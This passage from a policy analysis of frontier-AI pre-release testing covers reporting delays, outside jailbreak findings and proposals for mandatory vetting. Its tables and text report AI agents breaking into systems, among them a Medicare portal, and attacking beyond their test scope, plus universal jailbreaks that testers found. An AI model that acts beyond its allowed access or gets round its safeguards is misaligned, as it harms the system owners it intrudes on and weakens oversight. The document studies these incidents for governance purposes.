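| Case | First known harmful action | When the developer or tester found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | At least six months |
| Earliest of Anthropic's other three cases | April | 24 July | About three months |
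| OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Nine days |
| AISI's test on the live internet | 25 July | 28 July | Up to three days |

OpenAI disclosed its role the day after it made the connection, so a stricter reporting deadline would hardly have helped. If New York's rule had applied to the April case, Anthropic could have reported it on 27 July, three months after the intrusion, and still met the deadline. A duty to monitor tests live, or to search their transcripts within a few days, would shorten such delays much more than a stricter deadline would.

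The Australian government learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare portal in June, a similar gap of about three months. The government could not look for damage in the meantime, whether or not the agent was taking part in a test.

None of these reporting duties requires the developer to warn the victims, who may not find out on their own, as Anthropic's incidents showed. Ordinary data-breach laws help little because they mostly bind the organisation that held the data, which can't act until it knows about the breach. The new laws also place their duties on developers, so they may not bind a tester such as Irregular or AISI when its own environment fails. For now, the developer and tester have to settle in their contract who warns the victims.

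The EU code requires signatories to reassess their safety frameworks when they have reason to think the frameworks no longer work. Its examples of such reasons include serious incidents and near misses involving "similar models", so a break-in by one developer's agent could oblige its competitors to review their own precautions.

### Have outside findings changed releases?

Outside findings have led developers to add safeguards, and two models were withdrawn after one such finding. It is harder to show that outside findings have delayed a launch.

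| Model | Outside finding | What happened | Evidence of a causal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Universal jailbreak found by AISI | OpenAI updated the safeguards | Documented by OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 | Universal jailbreaks found by AISI in every round | OpenAI improved the safeguards | Documented by OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 | None published as the reason | OpenAI limited the first release to selected partners | The government's request is documented, its reasons are not |
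| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Jailbreak reportedly found by Amazon researchers | Anthropic withdrew both models | Strong evidence for the trigger, weaker for the motive |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacks outside the scope in AISI's simulations | OpenAI published the finding and released the model | No visible change to the release |

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, and the public got Fable 5 back after 18 days. Rasser writes that in the 24 hours before the order, researchers at Amazon, which was not acting as an invited tester, reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary.

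This sequence makes it very likely that the jailbreak triggered the order, but it doesn't establish that the danger justified the order or that nothing else influenced it. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and it is unclear whether anyone independent had checked the jailbreak. The Pentagon had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February. In *Check Before Launch* (2026), Sexton, of the think tank Third Way, points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and met a very different response. The government didn't explain why it lifted the restrictions or what Anthropic had changed.

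Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible but may not be the whole reason, because OpenAI had announced a week before the action against Anthropic that it would comply with the voluntary order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). AISI also found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its release, but the timing alone does not show that they prompted the government's request.

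No invited tester's finding visibly delayed a launch in any of these cases. OpenAI may have fixed the problems quickly enough to keep to its schedule, or the findings may have arrived too late to change it. Outsiders can't tell which unless developers disclose their planned launch dates.

### Should testing be mandatory?

Sexton argues that the US should require independent vetting before release, as it does for cars and medicines, because developers can leave a voluntary scheme. Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US technology policy organisation, proposes a 30-day review by a new statutory agency, with outside validation and written findings. The agency could match its response to the problem, for example by requiring only a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, or by imposing temporary restrictions for a dangerous ability with weak safeguards.

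Their best evidence is the order against Anthropic. The administration imposed its own form of licensing ten days after signing an executive order that disclaimed licensing. Companies now face government control over releases, with no published criteria, so keeping the present arrangement would not spare them that control.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes mandatory approval. It warns that a government might begin by requiring safeguards against cyber weapons and later require a model to agree with federal policy. It also argues that CAISI's voluntary testing already serves the purpose. The concern about government overreach is serious, and people who favour regulation share it. The Center for American Progress supports requirements for frontier models, but wants disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override whenever a president restricts one.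 The argument that voluntary testing is enough has been weaker since June, when such testing did not prevent the government from acting on a private report.

This objection applies mainly to a government's power to block a release. A law could instead require developers to admit qualified testers, give them enough time and let them publish their findings, while leaving the release decision to the developer. Officials would then have less opportunity to apply political pressure, but a company could still release a model despite a bad result.

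Delay is a more practical concern. Sexton concedes that frontier models appear every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. Rasser replies that a 30-day review could run largely alongside the testing that developers already do. Thirty days is close to the EU code's guideline of at least 20 business days, but it is ten times as long as Apollo had with Astra. A developer would therefore have to finish its model earlier or accept some delay.

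Secrecy could weaken even a well-designed scheme. Officials reasonably want to keep cyber benchmarks classified, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers train for the test. But Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview of the US framework, which gives large companies a head start. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the benchmarks secret but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so developers at least know whether the review applies to them. That would solve much of the problem with little harm to security.

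Mandatory testing could also give false assurance. Several proposals in Congress rely on private auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model, even during development. Sexton worries that auditors might approve models without proper scrutiny because the laboratories would pay them, and notes that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before launch whether a model should be released. Even honest testers miss problems. AISI expected to find more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 even after OpenAI had dealt with all those AISI had reported, so certifying the model as "safe" would have overstated the results. Testers should instead certify what they tested, for how long and with what access.

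The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal to strengthen CAISI as the federal evaluator, write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law, and then bar states from making their own. This would spare developers from following different rules in each state and might extend Illinois's audit nationwide, but it would also stop a state from going further if the federal rules proved too weak.

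CAISI is too small to carry out a testing mandate. According to Rasser, it has roughly 30 staff and $30 million in total funding since 2024, and it spends about a tenth as much per year as its British counterpart. Even if CAISI had spent all that money on its 40 or so evaluations, it would have had about $750,000 for each. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing in six days reviewing one incident. Estimates of what CAISI needs range from $84 million to $100 million a year. If Congress made testing mandatory without providing money on that scale, developers would either wait in a queue or receive approval after a superficial test.
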